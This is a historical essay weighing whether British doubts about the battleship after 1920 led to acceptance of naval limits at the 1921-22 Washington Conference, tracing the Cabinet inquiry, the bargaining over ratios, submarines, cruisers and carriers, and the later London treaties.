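At the end of December Lloyd George appointed Bonar Law to chair the inquiry, with five other members. Beatty and Walter Long represented the Admiralty. The others were Winston Churchill, Secretary of State for War and Air; Sir Robert Horne, President of the Board of Trade; and Sir Eric Geddes, Minister of Transport, who had been First Lord of the Admiralty from 1917 to January 1919. The group looked evenly divided between supporters of the navy and supporters of economy, but Long was too ill to attend most of the meetings, and Bonar Law would draft the report. According to Hansard (1921), Bonar Law told the Commons on 21 February that the inquiry had not finished and that the government would not lay its report before the House.

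Lloyd George had wanted to hear from "men who favoured the 'little ship'", but Beatty had a large part in choosing the witnesses. Rear-Admiral Roger Keyes advised the Admiralty not to call one admiral until the man had decided that submarines would not replace the battleship. Sir Percy Scott refused to appear because he suspected a trap to stop him speaking in public. Sir Eustace Tennyson d'Eyncourt, whose hull bulges were a large part of the navy's defence against torpedoes, did not give evidence either. Gamble suggests that Beatty may have wanted to avoid questions about the cost of docks wide enough for bulged ships.

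Air Marshal Sir Hugh Trenchard, the Chief of the Air Staff, thought that an expanded air force could take over the task of preventing an invasion. He was more cautious about the battleship, saying that if the country concentrated on developing aircraft, the capital ship would lose much of its importance and become "an insurance for which we cannot afford to pay the premiums". The retired Major-General Sir Frederick Sykes went much further, telling the inquiry that all warships would soon be obsolete and that new inventions might make a battleship programme useless by the time the yards completed it. Rear-Admiral Charles de Bartolomé, a wartime member of the Admiralty's governing board, largely agreed with Sykes and advised the navy to put off building capital ships.

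Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the Assistant Chief of the Naval Staff, answered for the Admiralty. He argued that aircraft would have trouble finding a fleet and gathering in sufficient numbers, and that those flying from ships could not carry much. Their bombs, he said, would explode on a battleship's upper works before they could pierce the armour. The Admiralty added in a paper that anti-aircraft fire would make air attacks useless. Chatfield was right about most bombs of the time, but his objections did not cover near misses, which sank the *Ostfriesland* that July.

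Horne thought ten or fifteen torpedo aircraft attacking together would defeat a ship like *Hood*, and that fighters could not save her if the attackers brought fighters of their own. He had no naval training, but the raid on Taranto almost twenty years later came close to what he described.

The Admiralty called Captain Max Horton to speak about submarines. He had commanded three of them in the war and later a flotilla. Geddes asked him about the magnetic torpedo, a new type that a ship's magnetic field would set off. Horton replied that people with little experience of the sea were exaggerating what such weapons could do and how easily a crew could bring them into action.

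Keyes, who had commanded the Dover Patrol in 1918, testified that the navy had overcome the submarine, chiefly with mines. Geddes said he was amazed, and insisted that the navy had only held the submarine back for a time in the spring of 1918, and that it was becoming more dangerous again in the last months of the war. Geddes had been the minister responsible for the navy during those months, so his doubts deserve more weight than Horne's, but they concerned the safety of merchant ships, not the battleship's value against an enemy's surface fleet.

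Bonar Law asked Keyes how he would fight the United States. Keyes said he would take the battle fleet to Bermuda. He admitted that it could not keep the route to Canada open all the time, though it could escort a large convoy. "You would lose the war and lose Canada for the time being," Bonar Law told him. He then asked whether smaller ships, submarines and aircraft could not threaten American trade just as well. The prospect of losing Canada was a good argument against preparing for a war with the United States, but a weaker one against the battleship. Lloyd George had already said that Canada's border was indefensible, and it would have remained so whatever kind of warship Britain built.

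Rear-Admiral Herbert Richmond was the most useful witness for the ministers who wanted to save money, because they could accept his case for the battleship and still refuse to order one. In December he had sent his views to Lloyd George through Hankey, without telling his superiors. He now testified that the capital ship was still the basis of sea power and that submarines could not seriously interfere with it in open waters. But he said a navy also needed cruisers, flotillas and bases, and without them "the great ships will be useless". He argued that Britain's strength depended on restoring its credit and trade, and he did not think it could afford the Admiralty's programme as well. He recommended research, and perhaps a smaller battleship that the navy could build in larger numbers.

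### A report on facing pages

The inquiry's members could not agree when they reported on 2 March 1921. Bonar Law's conclusions, which Geddes and Horne supported, took up the left-hand pages of the report. Beatty's, which Churchill and Long supported, were printed opposite so that readers could compare them.

Bonar Law's group did not think the witnesses had shown the capital ship to be obsolete, but it doubted the wisdom of building "big and costly vessels at the present time". It relied particularly on Richmond and de Bartolomé. Beatty wrote that the capital ship remained the material basis of sea power and that Britain must start building some at once to keep the one-power standard. Churchill thought the case for the capital ship was overwhelming and complained that the chairman had given too much weight to any evidence against it. He wanted four new capital ships a year for four or five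 years.

Jellicoe's test for when to stop building battleships was whether another weapon had beaten them. Bonar Law, Geddes and Horne accepted that none had yet done so, but they still advised against building new ones. This is sensible if waiting costs little and may reveal a better way to spend the money. Beatty replied that waiting would be expensive, because firms that made armour and heavy guns could not survive without orders. One armour works near Manchester had already closed, and Vickers had taken a Japanese order for 7,600 tons of plate. Hansard (1921) records the same worry in a question to Bonar Law on 22 February.

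The left-hand pages therefore show three ministers who were unsure of the battleship's future, rather than convinced it was finished, and who did not want to pay for more battleships yet. Both halves of the inquiry also agreed that a war against Japan would require a naval base at Singapore. The Admiralty wanted the base so that it could send its capital ships to the Pacific. The Cabinet approved the plan in June, on condition that the government spent little on it for two years. It is hard to see why ministers would have wanted the base if they expected the battle fleet to be useless.

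The public learned little of this. In January the *Daily Chronicle* announced that the inquiry had decided against big ships. A cable of 30 January, printed in a New Zealand newspaper as *Naval Problems*, reported that the inquiry was still taking evidence and that the Cabinet would probably consult the Dominions before making a final decision. On 2 March, the date of the report, a retired admiral asked in the Commons whether the government would build capital ships in the coming year. Bonar Law replied that he could not yet make a statement (Hansard, 1921).

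Within two weeks Lloyd George had decided to give the Admiralty money to start building, according to Navy General Board, a website for naval enthusiasts. The naval historian Stephen Roskill, whom Gamble summarises, describes a bargain in which the Admiralty would cut its costs, partly by keeping sixteen capital ships in full commission instead of twenty, and the Cabinet would authorise four new ones. Ministers would call the new ships replacements, so as not to help Americans who wanted a bigger US navy. The Cabinet approved the plan on 20 July, after the Chancellor warned it about the expense. The four battlecruisers would cost about £37.5 million and, at 48,000 tons each, would be larger than *Hood*.

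Bonar Law, who wrote the sceptical pages, had temporarily retired from the government by then, so he was not in the Cabinet when it approved the ships or when it accepted the limits.

The Cabinet's order for four capital ships suggests that it had not lost faith in them, but it could also have ordered them for bargaining. President Harding's invitation to a conference had arrived ten days earlier, and unfinished ships are useful in a negotiation. Lloyd George told the Dominion prime ministers that month that Britain was building so that nobody could dictate to it diplomatically. On 1 November the Cabinet also allowed its delegation to announce a further programme of capital ships purely for bargaining. Churchill had suggested this, saying that it had worked on Germany before the war. Such a programme could be useful even if ministers doubted the value of battleships, provided that the Americans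 and Japanese believed in them.

### Money, Ireland, Canada and the United States

The financial explanation dates from 1922, when Raymond Buell argued that Britain could not afford a new arms race. Harold and Margaret Sprout made much the same case in 1940. Paul Kennedy's *Strategy and Diplomacy* briefly attributes Britain's decision to accept limits to economic weakness.

Gamble replies that four capital ships, costing £38 million in total and built over three years, would have taken less than £13 million a year, under 1 per cent of the government's 1920-21 budget of more than £1,400 million. This understates the burden, because the Admiralty had asked for eight ships. It estimated that the eight would cost £75 million, with spending reaching a peak of £20.5 million in 1923-24. That peak was about a quarter of what the government originally budgeted for the whole navy in 1920-21, and it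 would have come while the Treasury was looking for huge cuts.

But he is probably right that Britain could have found the money if ministers had wanted the ships badly enough. Doubt about the battleship could therefore still have played some part even if the Cabinet's reasons were financial, because whether £75 million seemed too much depended partly on what ministers expected to get for it.

Roger Dingman, in *Power in the Pacific* (1976), explains the Cabinet's decision by domestic politics. He argues that Lloyd George put Ireland above everything in the summer of 1921 and used the conference to escape several other problems while he held his coalition together. Dingman also rejects the idea that the negotiators limited battleships because they thought them obsolete, and says that precisely the opposite was true. Gamble replies that sacrificing the navy for an Irish settlement would have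 been strange unless the government already valued battleships less. This is a fair objection to a theory based on Ireland alone, but strikes and unemployment also gave the government reasons to want the savings.

Canadian historians have given much of the credit to their prime minister, Arthur Meighen, who at a conference of Dominion leaders that summer opposed renewing Britain's alliance with Japan. The British Cabinet had already decided on 30 May to seek a conference on the Pacific, so Meighen did not have to persuade it. His refusal to help pay for the fleet probably mattered more. Australia and New Zealand had offered to contribute in proportion to their white populations, but withdrew their offers when Canada refused.

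Other writers, including John Vinson and Michael Fry, stress the British desire for friendship with the United States. Several ministers certainly wanted that friendship, but Gamble finds only one, Long's successor Lord Lee, who wanted to base naval policy on it. Churchill preferred to rely on British battleships.

Gamble accepts that several of these pressures were real, and in his conclusion he concedes that the ministers' loss of faith in the battleship would not have mattered without American building and the state of the Exchequer. Doubt could then be at most one of several causes. To show that it was a cause at all, he needs a decision that American building and the Exchequer do not fully explain, and his best candidate is the building holiday.

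### The Cabinet's orders on the building holiday

The Cabinet and the Admiralty were both willing to accept limits. The Admiralty had been telling ministers since October 1919 that Britain must either build or reach an agreement with the Americans. In October 1921 its board wrote that "a substantial reduction should suit our policy", because capital ships took money from everything else the navy needed. Beatty and his colleagues had as much faith in the battleship as anyone in Britain, but they were willing to limit it if Britain kept equality with the United States.

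They did object to the building holiday. Hughes proposed it on 12 November, and Beatty immediately began to criticise it. With no orders for ten years, the armament firms would lose their plant and skilled workers. Britain would then have to begin fourteen ships between 1932 and 1934, more than its yards could build at once. The Admiralty preferred to start two ships every three years. It estimated that building new armour plants after a long gap would cost about £30 million, and that keeping the industry alive with subsidies would cost £5 million to £6 million a year. Arthur Balfour, the former prime minister who led the British delegation, took up these arguments in his telegrams to London.

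Lloyd George rejected them on 15 November. He valued the holiday because it was a complete stop, and he would rather pay subsidies than spoil its effect on world peace. He also warned that Britain and the United States would be left with "powerful, costly, but obsolescent" fleets.

Gamble reads this as proof that the Prime Minister no longer believed in the battleship. But in the telegram Lloyd George called the existing fleets obsolescent mainly because nearly all their ships dated from before Jutland. He wrote that submarines would be a much greater danger to these ships than to the new ones Britain and America had planned. He even listed as an advantage of the holiday that no superior battleship could appear and make the existing ones obsolete. He evidently still thought a new battleship would be considerably better than an old one.

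His later messages are better evidence for Gamble. On 24 November he told Balfour that Britain's capital ships were "becoming obsolete as regards resisting attack by submarines and air attack". A telegram at the start of December cited the capital ship's uncertain future as a reason to accept the holiday. Ministers could not rule out that within ten years new aircraft, submarines, torpedoes and shells would make it impossible to build one that could withstand attack, especially within the treaty's size limit. The forecast was reasonable, and the telegram is the closest the Cabinet came to saying that doubt about the battleship made the holiday attractive.

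The same telegram described two new battleships for Britain as a welcome exception to the holiday. They would strengthen the fleet relative to the other fleets and give work to shipyards on the Clyde and the Tyne.

The Admiralty also expected submarines and aircraft to improve over the ten years, but it drew the opposite conclusion, that Britain should keep designing and building capital ships so that they did not fall behind. The two sides disagreed more about whether to spend money to prevent the battleship's decline than about whether it might decline.

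On 10 December the Foreign Secretary sent Balfour an angry telegram, saying that Britain ought to accept an absolute ten-year holiday in capital ships and suggesting that British admirals were helping American ones to undermine their governments. Beatty denied the suggestion with "the utmost amazement". Balfour pointed out that the Americans had found the plan's faults for themselves, but after this he stopped trying to change the Cabinet's mind.

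According to Roskill, whom Gamble cites in a footnote, Churchill wrote the first draft of that telegram. In February he had supported Beatty at the inquiry and asked for as many as twenty new capital ships. If he could insist on the holiday in December, a minister could want one without doubting the battleship, so the holiday is much weaker evidence of a loss of faith. A holiday that bound everyone would also stop the American programme, which was the main reason Churchill and Beatty had wanted new British ships.

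The Cabinet's attitude to smaller warships fits Gamble's argument better. In the telegrams, ministers insisted that Britain must be free to build cruisers and destroyers unless the conference abolished submarines. Ministers who cared only about saving money would have welcomed limits on these ships too. They evidently considered the submarine a more urgent danger than an enemy battle fleet and were prepared to pay for protection against it. Still, a government that wanted large savings would have started with capital ships anyway, since they were by far the most expensive.

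### A cause, or a reason for saving money

On 20 December 1920, nine days before Lloyd George appointed the inquiry, Hankey wrote in his diary that the Prime Minister was irritable with him about it and wanted "to be able to prove that the Capital Ship is doomed". Hankey had told him that the Admiralty's arguments looked incontrovertible. At about the same time, Lloyd George told Lord Riddell, a newspaper owner and friend, that a big shipbuilding programme would be a great mistake "at the moment".

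The diary suggests that he had chosen the verdict before hearing the evidence. He may still have believed it, since people often look for proof of something they already suspect. He had some reason to believe it, because Jellicoe had told him in 1917 that Britain's mastery of the surface was "quite useless" if submarines paralysed its shipping. He also expressed doubts in private telegrams in 1921, when he had no voters to impress, but he was using those doubts to overrule the admirals and so had reason to make the doubts sound strong.

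The order of events suggests that concern about money came before doubt about the battleship. The Admiralty had asked for new ships in July 1920, and the Cabinet did little. Lloyd George proposed his inquiry only in December, a week after the Finance Committee had asked for £100 million in cuts, and he spoke about debt before he spoke about the battleship. Geddes questioned the admirals in January, and by October he was leading a committee to find savings across the government. The committee suggested postponing the new capital ships until after the conference. The two motives are hard to separate, because doubts about the battleship gave ministers a reason to cut spending, and the need to cut spending made them more willing to accept those doubts.

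Doubt was also politically useful. By asking whether battleships were still worth having, Lloyd George could delay the expense while keeping the promise of a one-power standard. If the government had said only that it could not afford to match the Americans, it would have been admitting that it had given up that standard.

On this evidence, doubts about the battleship probably did not lead the Cabinet to accept limits. American competition and the cost of meeting it were reason enough, and had persuaded even the Admiralty. The doubts probably did make ministers more comfortable imposing the building holiday on their naval advisers, though Churchill's draft suggests that ministers might well have imposed it anyway.

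Some of the documents that could settle this more firmly, the report and proceedings of the inquiry, are at Kew in The National Archives' *Capital Ship in the Navy*. Beatty's own files are at the National Maritime Museum in Greenwich. The museum's *Papers on Capital ship versus submarine* begin on 6 December 1920, the day before Lloyd George proposed the inquiry. Its *Further papers on Capital ship versus submarine* include evidence from January and, according to the catalogue, a draft of the report with proposed amendments. The draft might show whether Bonar Law's group first called the battleship obsolete and then retreated from that view, or objected to the price from the beginning.

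Cabinet minutes are less promising, since they often record a decision but little of the discussion. The private papers of Lloyd George and Austen Chamberlain, which Gamble did not examine, might be more useful. A letter from before November 1920 in which Lloyd George questioned the battleship without mentioning its cost would considerably strengthen the case that doubt was a cause. A request to Hankey for arguments to use against the Admiralty's estimates would weaken it.

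## What the powers bargained hardest over at the Washington Conference

The British records do not settle what ministers believed, but how governments bargained offers further evidence. If they had thought battleships nearly worthless, they should have given them up with little dispute and bargained harder over submarines and aircraft. This test is imperfect, because a government that privately doubted the battleship might still have haggled over it if its rivals did not share those doubts. But it is hard to see why every government would have haggled over battleships if none of them cared about them.

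Hughes got most of the scrapping he asked for. Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012), a short history by the arms control specialist Michael Krepon, compares his opening plan with the outcome:

| | Tons to give up in Hughes's plan | Tons given up under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| British Empire | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 449,000 | 415,000 |
| Total | 1,878,000 | 1,777,000 |

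The delegates argued mainly about relative strength. Three months of bargaining reduced the tonnage to be scrapped by about 5 per cent, roughly what one would expect if nobody much minded losing battleships. But even a firm believer in the battleship could accept cuts that every navy shared, and some of the tonnage was easy to give up because it existed only on paper, including Britain's four battlecruisers.

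### Sixty per cent or seventy

Hughes proposed limiting Japan's capital ships to 60 per cent of the American tonnage. Admiral Baron Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the plan in principle but told the press that Japan deserved slightly more. By 16 November the British delegation knew that he wanted 70 per cent.

Under the treaty's ceilings, the extra ten points Japan wanted came to 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. But by the US Naval War College's rule of squares, they would have raised Japan's fighting strength from 36 to 49 per cent of America's. Japanese planners had calculated that they needed 70 per cent of an enemy's strength to win in their home waters, according to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019).

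Hughes would not discuss what each country needed, telling Kato that this would lead to "endless and inconclusive discussion". He wanted to base the ratio on the ships each navy already had. In the U.S. State Department telegram *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Warren)*, he called the ratio of ten to six "essential" and said that existing strength was closer to ten to five.

The powers then argued over how to measure existing naval strength. The Americans gave each unfinished ship credit for the share of the work already done. Japanese naval advisers wanted to leave out unfinished ships, since they could not fight, and to count battleships older than the *Dreadnought*. Both changes would have helped Japan. According to Gamble, the Americans raised their estimate of Japan's existing strength from 49 per cent to about 58 per cent but refused to raise it to 70.

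American officers took the ten points just as seriously. The General Board warned that a ratio of ten to seven would let Japan "carry forward her aggressive policies in the Far East". Pratt, an officer who had helped Hughes draft his plan, called the ratio "the Big Thing of this conference" in a memorandum that Douglas quotes in *The Submarine and the Washington Conference of 1921*. Pratt offered to resign if the government departed from it.

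Kato wanted an agreement. The battle fleet took about a third of Japan's national budget in 1921, and the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that he saw an advantage in any treaty that also shrank the American fleet. On 1 December he told Balfour that he needed something to show the Japanese public in return for accepting 60 per cent. He suggested that the United States stop fortifying its Pacific islands, and named Manila, Guam and Hawaii. Balfour pointed out that Manila and Guam were each about 1,300 miles from Japan, while Hawaii was 3,374 miles away.

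Hughes at first proposed a weaker rule, under which a power that wanted to fortify an island would tell the other, which could then end the whole naval agreement. Balfour thought this would make the treaty unstable and persuaded him to take Kato's version to President Harding. Article XIX of the treaty froze fortifications and naval bases in the Philippines, Guam, Hong Kong and Japan's outlying islands, but not in Hawaii. Britain could still build its base at Singapore, because the article covered British possessions only east of 110 degrees east longitude, and Singapore lies about six degrees west of that line.

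The exchange made sense only if battle fleets mattered. Without a fortified base in the western Pacific, an American fleet that crossed the ocean could not repair its ships nearby, so Japan's 60 per cent would count for more in Japanese waters. Arms Control Wonk quotes the historian Arthur Tiedemann, who judged that the treaty left Japan too weak to invade the eastern Pacific and made American operations in the western Pacific extremely difficult.

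### The price of the *Mutsu*

Hughes's plan let each of the three largest navies keep one recently completed ship: the British *Hood*, the American *Maryland* and the Japanese *Nagato*. It listed *Nagato*'s sister, *Mutsu*, among the unfinished ships to scrap. The Japanese replied that she was complete and already with the fleet. This is believable, since the British government had expected in February that Japan would finish her by the middle of the year (Hansard, 1921). Kato told Balfour that the savings of Japanese schoolchildren had helped pay for her.

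The dispute over the *Mutsu*, a Japanese battleship of 33,800 tons, changed the Japanese, American and British fleets. Navy General Board follows the bargaining through the minutes that Hankey took from 12 to 14 December. Hughes said that if Japan kept the *Mutsu*, the United States and Britain would have to build as well. He first proposed to finish the *Colorado* and the *Washington*, but later replaced the *Washington* with the *West Virginia* because the navy had spent more on it, and the *Washington* became the target ship of 1924.

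Balfour answered that Britain had nothing to match these ships, because the *Hood*'s design dated from before Jutland and had only been altered since. He asked for two of the 48,000-ton battlecruisers the Cabinet had ordered, and offered to scrap more old ships to make up for their size. Hughes insisted on 35,000 tons. He also wanted Britain to scrap the battlecruiser *Tiger*, but dropped this demand. Balfour accepted two ships of 35,000 tons, which became *Nelson* and *Rodney*, in exchange for four older battleships.

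As a result, the American allowance rose by 25,200 tons. The British allowance fell by 21,500 tons because the four old ships together weighed more than the two new ones. American officers still thought the exchange had favored Britain. Some of them, quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute's *Professional Notes*, expected the new British ships to be faster than the American ones and to make the Royal Navy the stronger fleet.

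The dispute over the *Mutsu* is weaker evidence of faith in the battleship than the dispute over the ratio. Kato had to think of the schoolchildren, and by mid-December he had stopped making the ship a condition. *The Naval Ratio*, a cable in New Zealand's online newspaper archive, Papers Past, reports that Japan accepted the ratio unconditionally but added an "earnest plea" to keep her. Navy General Board argues that the ships stood in for the balance of power between the three countries. But Hughes and Balfour had no such public feeling to satisfy, and each asked for two modern battleships in return for Japan's one. The British Cabinet wanted work for its shipyards, but that does not explain why Balfour fought for 48,000 tons or why Hughes refused.

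France was the last to settle. The Spectator (1921) reported that the French delegates claimed the right to build ten 35,000-ton battleships during the building holiday, so that their fleet would equal Japan's. Hughes appealed directly to the French Premier, Aristide Briand, who gave way within a few days.

### France and the submarine

According to his reply in Papers Past, Briand accepted the cut in capital ships, which he called "attacking ships", on the condition that France would not have to make a matching cut in light cruisers, torpedo boats and submarines. He considered those defensive. This is the clearest case at the conference of a government giving up battleships while keeping its freedom to build a newer weapon. It was not a great sacrifice for France, which did not begin a new capital ship until 1932, although the treaty would have allowed one in 1927.

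The Americans had first proposed a submarine limit higher than any navy's existing fleet. Lord Lee, the First Lord of the Admiralty, gave the existing tonnages in a speech reported in Papers Past. The table compares them with Hughes's first plan and the compromise he offered on 24 December, which would have kept the three smaller fleets at their existing size as the Americans counted it.

| | Existing tons (Lee) | First American plan | American compromise |
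|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 83,500 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| British Empire | 80,500 | 90,000 | 60,000 |
| Japan | 32,200 | 54,000 | 31,452 |
| France | 28,360 | Left open | 31,391 |
| Italy | 18,200 | Left open | 21,000 |

On 22 December Lee called for abolishing submarines. He argued that they were useful mainly for destroying merchant ships, and he offered to scrap the whole British force if the other powers would scrap theirs. Nobody supported him. Albert Sarraut, a French delegate, called the submarine an excellent defensive weapon for a country with few battleships, and Italy and Japan took a similar view.

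The U.S. Naval Institute's *Submarines and Disarmament Conferences* points out that the United States also opposed abolishing submarines to some extent, but that the objections of the other three powers spared it from saying so plainly. American officials were blunter in private. In a paper that Douglas quotes, Theodore Roosevelt Jr. argued that submarines would be most valuable against the two island empires, Britain and Japan. He wanted the United States to be the last country to propose limits on recent or future weapons. If every delegation had reasoned this way about new weapons and had also been indifferent to battleships, the conference would have gone as the theory predicts.

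Britain accepted Hughes's compromise of 60,000 tons of submarines. On 28 December France refused it and said it could not go below 90,000 tons, about three times what it had. It also wanted 350,000 tons of other auxiliary ships (a cable in Papers Past gives 330,000). Balfour called this a "somewhat singular contribution" to a conference on reducing armaments. He asked why 175,000 tons of capital ships needed 90,000 tons of submarines to scout for them, and concluded that France meant to attack trade. Admiral G. A. Ballard, a wartime director of naval operations, wrote in an article cabled to New Zealand and printed in Papers Past that so many submarines could also threaten the battle fleet, making the Channel more dangerous for British capital ships than the Germans had made the North Sea.

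The delegates gave up on limiting submarines and turned to rules for their use. Elihu Root, an American delegate, drafted a separate treaty that forbade using submarines against merchant shipping and treated violations as piracy. Pratt thought the treaty "made to be broken". France never ratified it, so it never took effect.

The failure to limit submarines only partly supports the theory. Four of the five powers were willing to accept some limit, although Japan wanted 54,000 tons and Italy wanted equality with France. The French may also have been using submarines as a bargaining chip. The cable that gives the figure of 330,000 tons reports a suspicion that France hoped to push Britain into a security pact.

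Britain and the United States both put limits on capital ships ahead of limits on submarines, which is harder to reconcile with a loss of faith in the battleship. Lee said openly that Britain would not endanger the agreement on capital ships for its views on submarines. Roosevelt had concluded a few days earlier that the powers should settle capital ships and, if necessary, give up the limit on submarine tonnage. If the two governments had believed that submarines had replaced the battleship, they would have had more reason to risk the agreement on capital ships to get a limit on submarines.

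### Cruisers without a number

Once submarines were free of limits, Britain would not accept a cap on the ships that hunted them. Churchill had already told Balfour in a secret dispatch that if the conference did not abolish submarines, Britain must have complete freedom in vessels below about 10,000 tons, even at the cost of "a complete rupture". Sir John Salmond, New Zealand's delegate, explained why in his official report, reproduced by Papers Past. On average only nine or ten German submarines had operated near the British coasts at a time, yet Britain had needed at least 3,000 craft to deal with them.

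The British also had an argument against any fixed ratio in cruisers. The Committee of Imperial Defence had told the delegation that Britain must base its numbers on the length of the sea routes that carried its food and supplies, not on how many cruisers other countries had. Battleships were meant to fight other battleships, so each navy could safely give some up if its rivals did the same. But Britain needed cruisers to guard its trade routes, and a treaty would not make those routes any shorter.

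The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers a navy could build. Nobody at Washington thought that cruisers decided wars. The powers left the number open because Britain needed many cruisers and the United States did not, and that difference did not depend on what anyone thought of the battleship.

### Why the conference left aircraft alone

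A committee of aviation experts considered whether to limit aircraft. Papers Past's *Air Forces*, a cable of 29 December, reported the committee's view that five powers could not feasibly set rules for using aeroplanes in war and that a wider conference should consider the matter. Aviation Week (1922) printed the report on limiting the number, character and use of aircraft at the end of January. The committee's main difficulty was that a country could convert civil aircraft to carry bombs. An effective limit would therefore have had to cover commercial flying, and the committee did not want to hold back a new industry.

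Salmond regretted the result. He noted that aircraft were a growing danger to warships, and that the treaty restricted the battleship while leaving free "the most formidable enemy which that ship may have to encounter". Admirers of Billy Mitchell would have agreed. But the committee's reason for leaving aircraft unrestricted would apply to any weapon that civilian factories can produce in large numbers, whether or not anyone thinks it will win wars. It applied less to battleships, which were much harder to build unnoticed.

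### The aircraft carrier

Carriers could take aircraft across an ocean, a distance Mitchell's bombers could not fly. The powers capped carriers even though they were new and improving quickly. In the memorandum in which he threatened to resign, Pratt ranked a limit on carriers second only to the limit on capital ships. Japan had wanted as many carriers as Britain and the United States, but settled for the same 60 per cent ratio it accepted in battleships.

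The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, allowed 135,000 tons of carriers each to the United States and the British Empire, 81,000 to Japan, and 60,000 each to France and Italy. No carrier could normally exceed 27,000 tons, so the two largest navies could each have five of that size. The treaty's definition of a carrier covered only ships of more than 10,000 tons, so a navy could build smaller ones without counting them toward its total.

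The navies gave up very little at the time by accepting limits on carriers. The American fleet had no carriers in 1921, and no power had to scrap one. The treaty classed every carrier built or under construction in November 1921 as "experimental", so its owner could replace it at once instead of waiting twenty years. The United States did not begin the last ship in its allowance, the *Wasp*, until 1936.

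Each power could also convert two capital ships that it would otherwise have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons each. The stated purpose was to save money. The US Navy converted two unfinished battlecruisers of the 1916 programme, *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, which entered service in 1927 and took up nearly half of its carrier allowance. In *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (Goldstein and Maurer 1994), the historian Ernest May reports a more general point by the international relations scholar Hedley Bull, that limits on battleships encouraged navies to develop carriers and submarines.

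The powers accepted a cap on aircraft carriers, whose future was promising but uncertain, because it left them room to build. This suggests that they were willing to limit more than the weapons they had stopped believing in. France faced the reverse situation with submarines. Hughes's compromise would have held it at its existing 31,391 tons, forcing it to abandon most of the submarine fleet it planned. In both cases the governments' choices depended heavily on what a limit would stop them from building.

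### The review clause

Delegates knew that their judgement of these weapons might soon be out of date. Article XXI required the United States to arrange for the five powers to review technical developments as soon as possible after the treaty had been in force for eight years. It also let any power ask for a conference earlier if changed circumstances affected its naval security.

The treaty took effect on 17 August 1923, so the review would have come in the second half of 1931, around the time the building holiday ended in November. The powers could then have decided whether battleships were still worth replacing before anyone laid down a new one. The clause did not let a dissatisfied power leave the treaty or change its terms on its own.

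This fits the uncertainty about the battleship's future in the British Cabinet's December telegram much better than it fits a belief that battleships were already obsolete. Governments that were sure of their obsolescence would not have needed to meet again to find out, or to provide for replacing their ships until 1936. The powers met in London in 1930, before the review was due.

### From cruisers to the London Treaty

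Navies responded to the limits by building large cruisers. The three largest navies did stop laying down battleships, apart from *Nelson* and *Rodney*. Arms Control Wonk writes that the treaty moved competition into heavy cruisers and submarines, but it goes too far in calling the building holiday a fiction for that reason. The gap in the treaty was still serious enough for President Calvin Coolidge to call a conference at Geneva in 1927.

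According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *From 1 June to 1 July* (1927), the Americans wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. They proposed about 250,000 tons of cruisers each for themselves and Britain. The British said they needed 70 cruisers to protect trade. To make this affordable, they suggested building many at 7,500 tons with 6-inch guns. Seventy ships of that size would total 525,000 tons, exactly what the Washington Treaty allowed Britain in battleships. Japan again wanted 70 per cent. The conference failed.

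In 1930 the three powers reached an agreement in London. Naval Gazing attributes the agreement to their determination not to repeat the failure at Geneva and to the collapse of the world economy, which left all of them short of money. The treaty limited destroyers as well as the types below. The submarine figure comes from the Naval Submarine League.

| | United States | British Empire | Japan | Japan as a share of the US |
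|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 15 | 15 | 9 | 60% |
| Heavy cruisers | 18 | 15 | 12 | 67% |
| Light cruisers (tons) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | 70% |
| Submarines (tons) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | 100% |

The powers also agreed not to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936, according to NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*. France and Italy refused to accept the limits on smaller warships.

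Time reported that Japan's delegates had gone to London to win 70 per cent in every class. They got it in light cruisers, came close in heavy cruisers and won equality in submarines, but stayed at 60 per cent in capital ships. This may be because the Washington Treaty had already fixed the battleship ratio until 1936, so Japan could negotiate freely only over the other types. The result could also suggest that the Americans and British still cared most about the battleship, but the treaty may be the simpler explanation.

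The London Treaty weakens the evidence from 1921 that the powers left submarines and cruisers alone because they valued them so highly. The three largest navies limited both types in 1930, though neither had become less useful. The change was in how much governments could afford and how far they were willing to compromise on numbers. *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968), a U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency study of agreements between the wars, finds that concern about expense lay behind every naval limit it examines, including two from the nineteenth century and the early 1900s.

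### Japan's notice of withdrawal

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that ended the Washington Treaty for all five powers. A new conference opened in London a year later, and Admiral Nagano Osami, who led the Japanese delegation, refused to discuss ratios. Japan wanted a "common upper limit", a single maximum for every navy. It also proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers on the grounds that they were offensive weapons. According to the U.S. State Department, the Americans told the conference that a common limit could not be the basis for an agreement. The Japanese then walked out.

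Geography explains Japan's offer to give up battleships better than a loss of faith in them does. Time's *Japanese Plan* pointed out that without carriers, long-range submarines and large ships able to cruise long distances, Japan could neither attack the West nor be attacked by it. In November 1937, free of all limits, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, the largest battleship ever built.

Japan withdrew over its inferior ratio, the same issue Kato had raised in November 1921. According to the 1968 study, Japan's leaders had come to value empire more than saving money. The study also warns that interwar agreements can provide "historical precedent for nearly any sophisticated argument one chooses to advance".

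Some later events are nevertheless hard to explain if doubts about the battleship had made the limits easy to accept. Aircraft improved greatly between 1922 and 1936, which should have increased the doubts and made the limits easier to keep. Instead, Italy laid down two battleships in 1934 and France began the *Richelieu* in 1935. In *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, Davis (1936) reported in May 1936 that Japan and Italy had not signed the new London treaty and that it no longer limited the total tonnage of anyone's fleet.

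## Whether states limit weapons they think decisive

The theory that doubts about the battleship made the 1922 limits easy to accept depends on a broader belief that governments limit only the weapons they can do without. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) defend a careful version of this belief in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*. They write about military AI but draw much of their evidence from attempts to limit weapons since the nineteenth century.

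### Military value and horror

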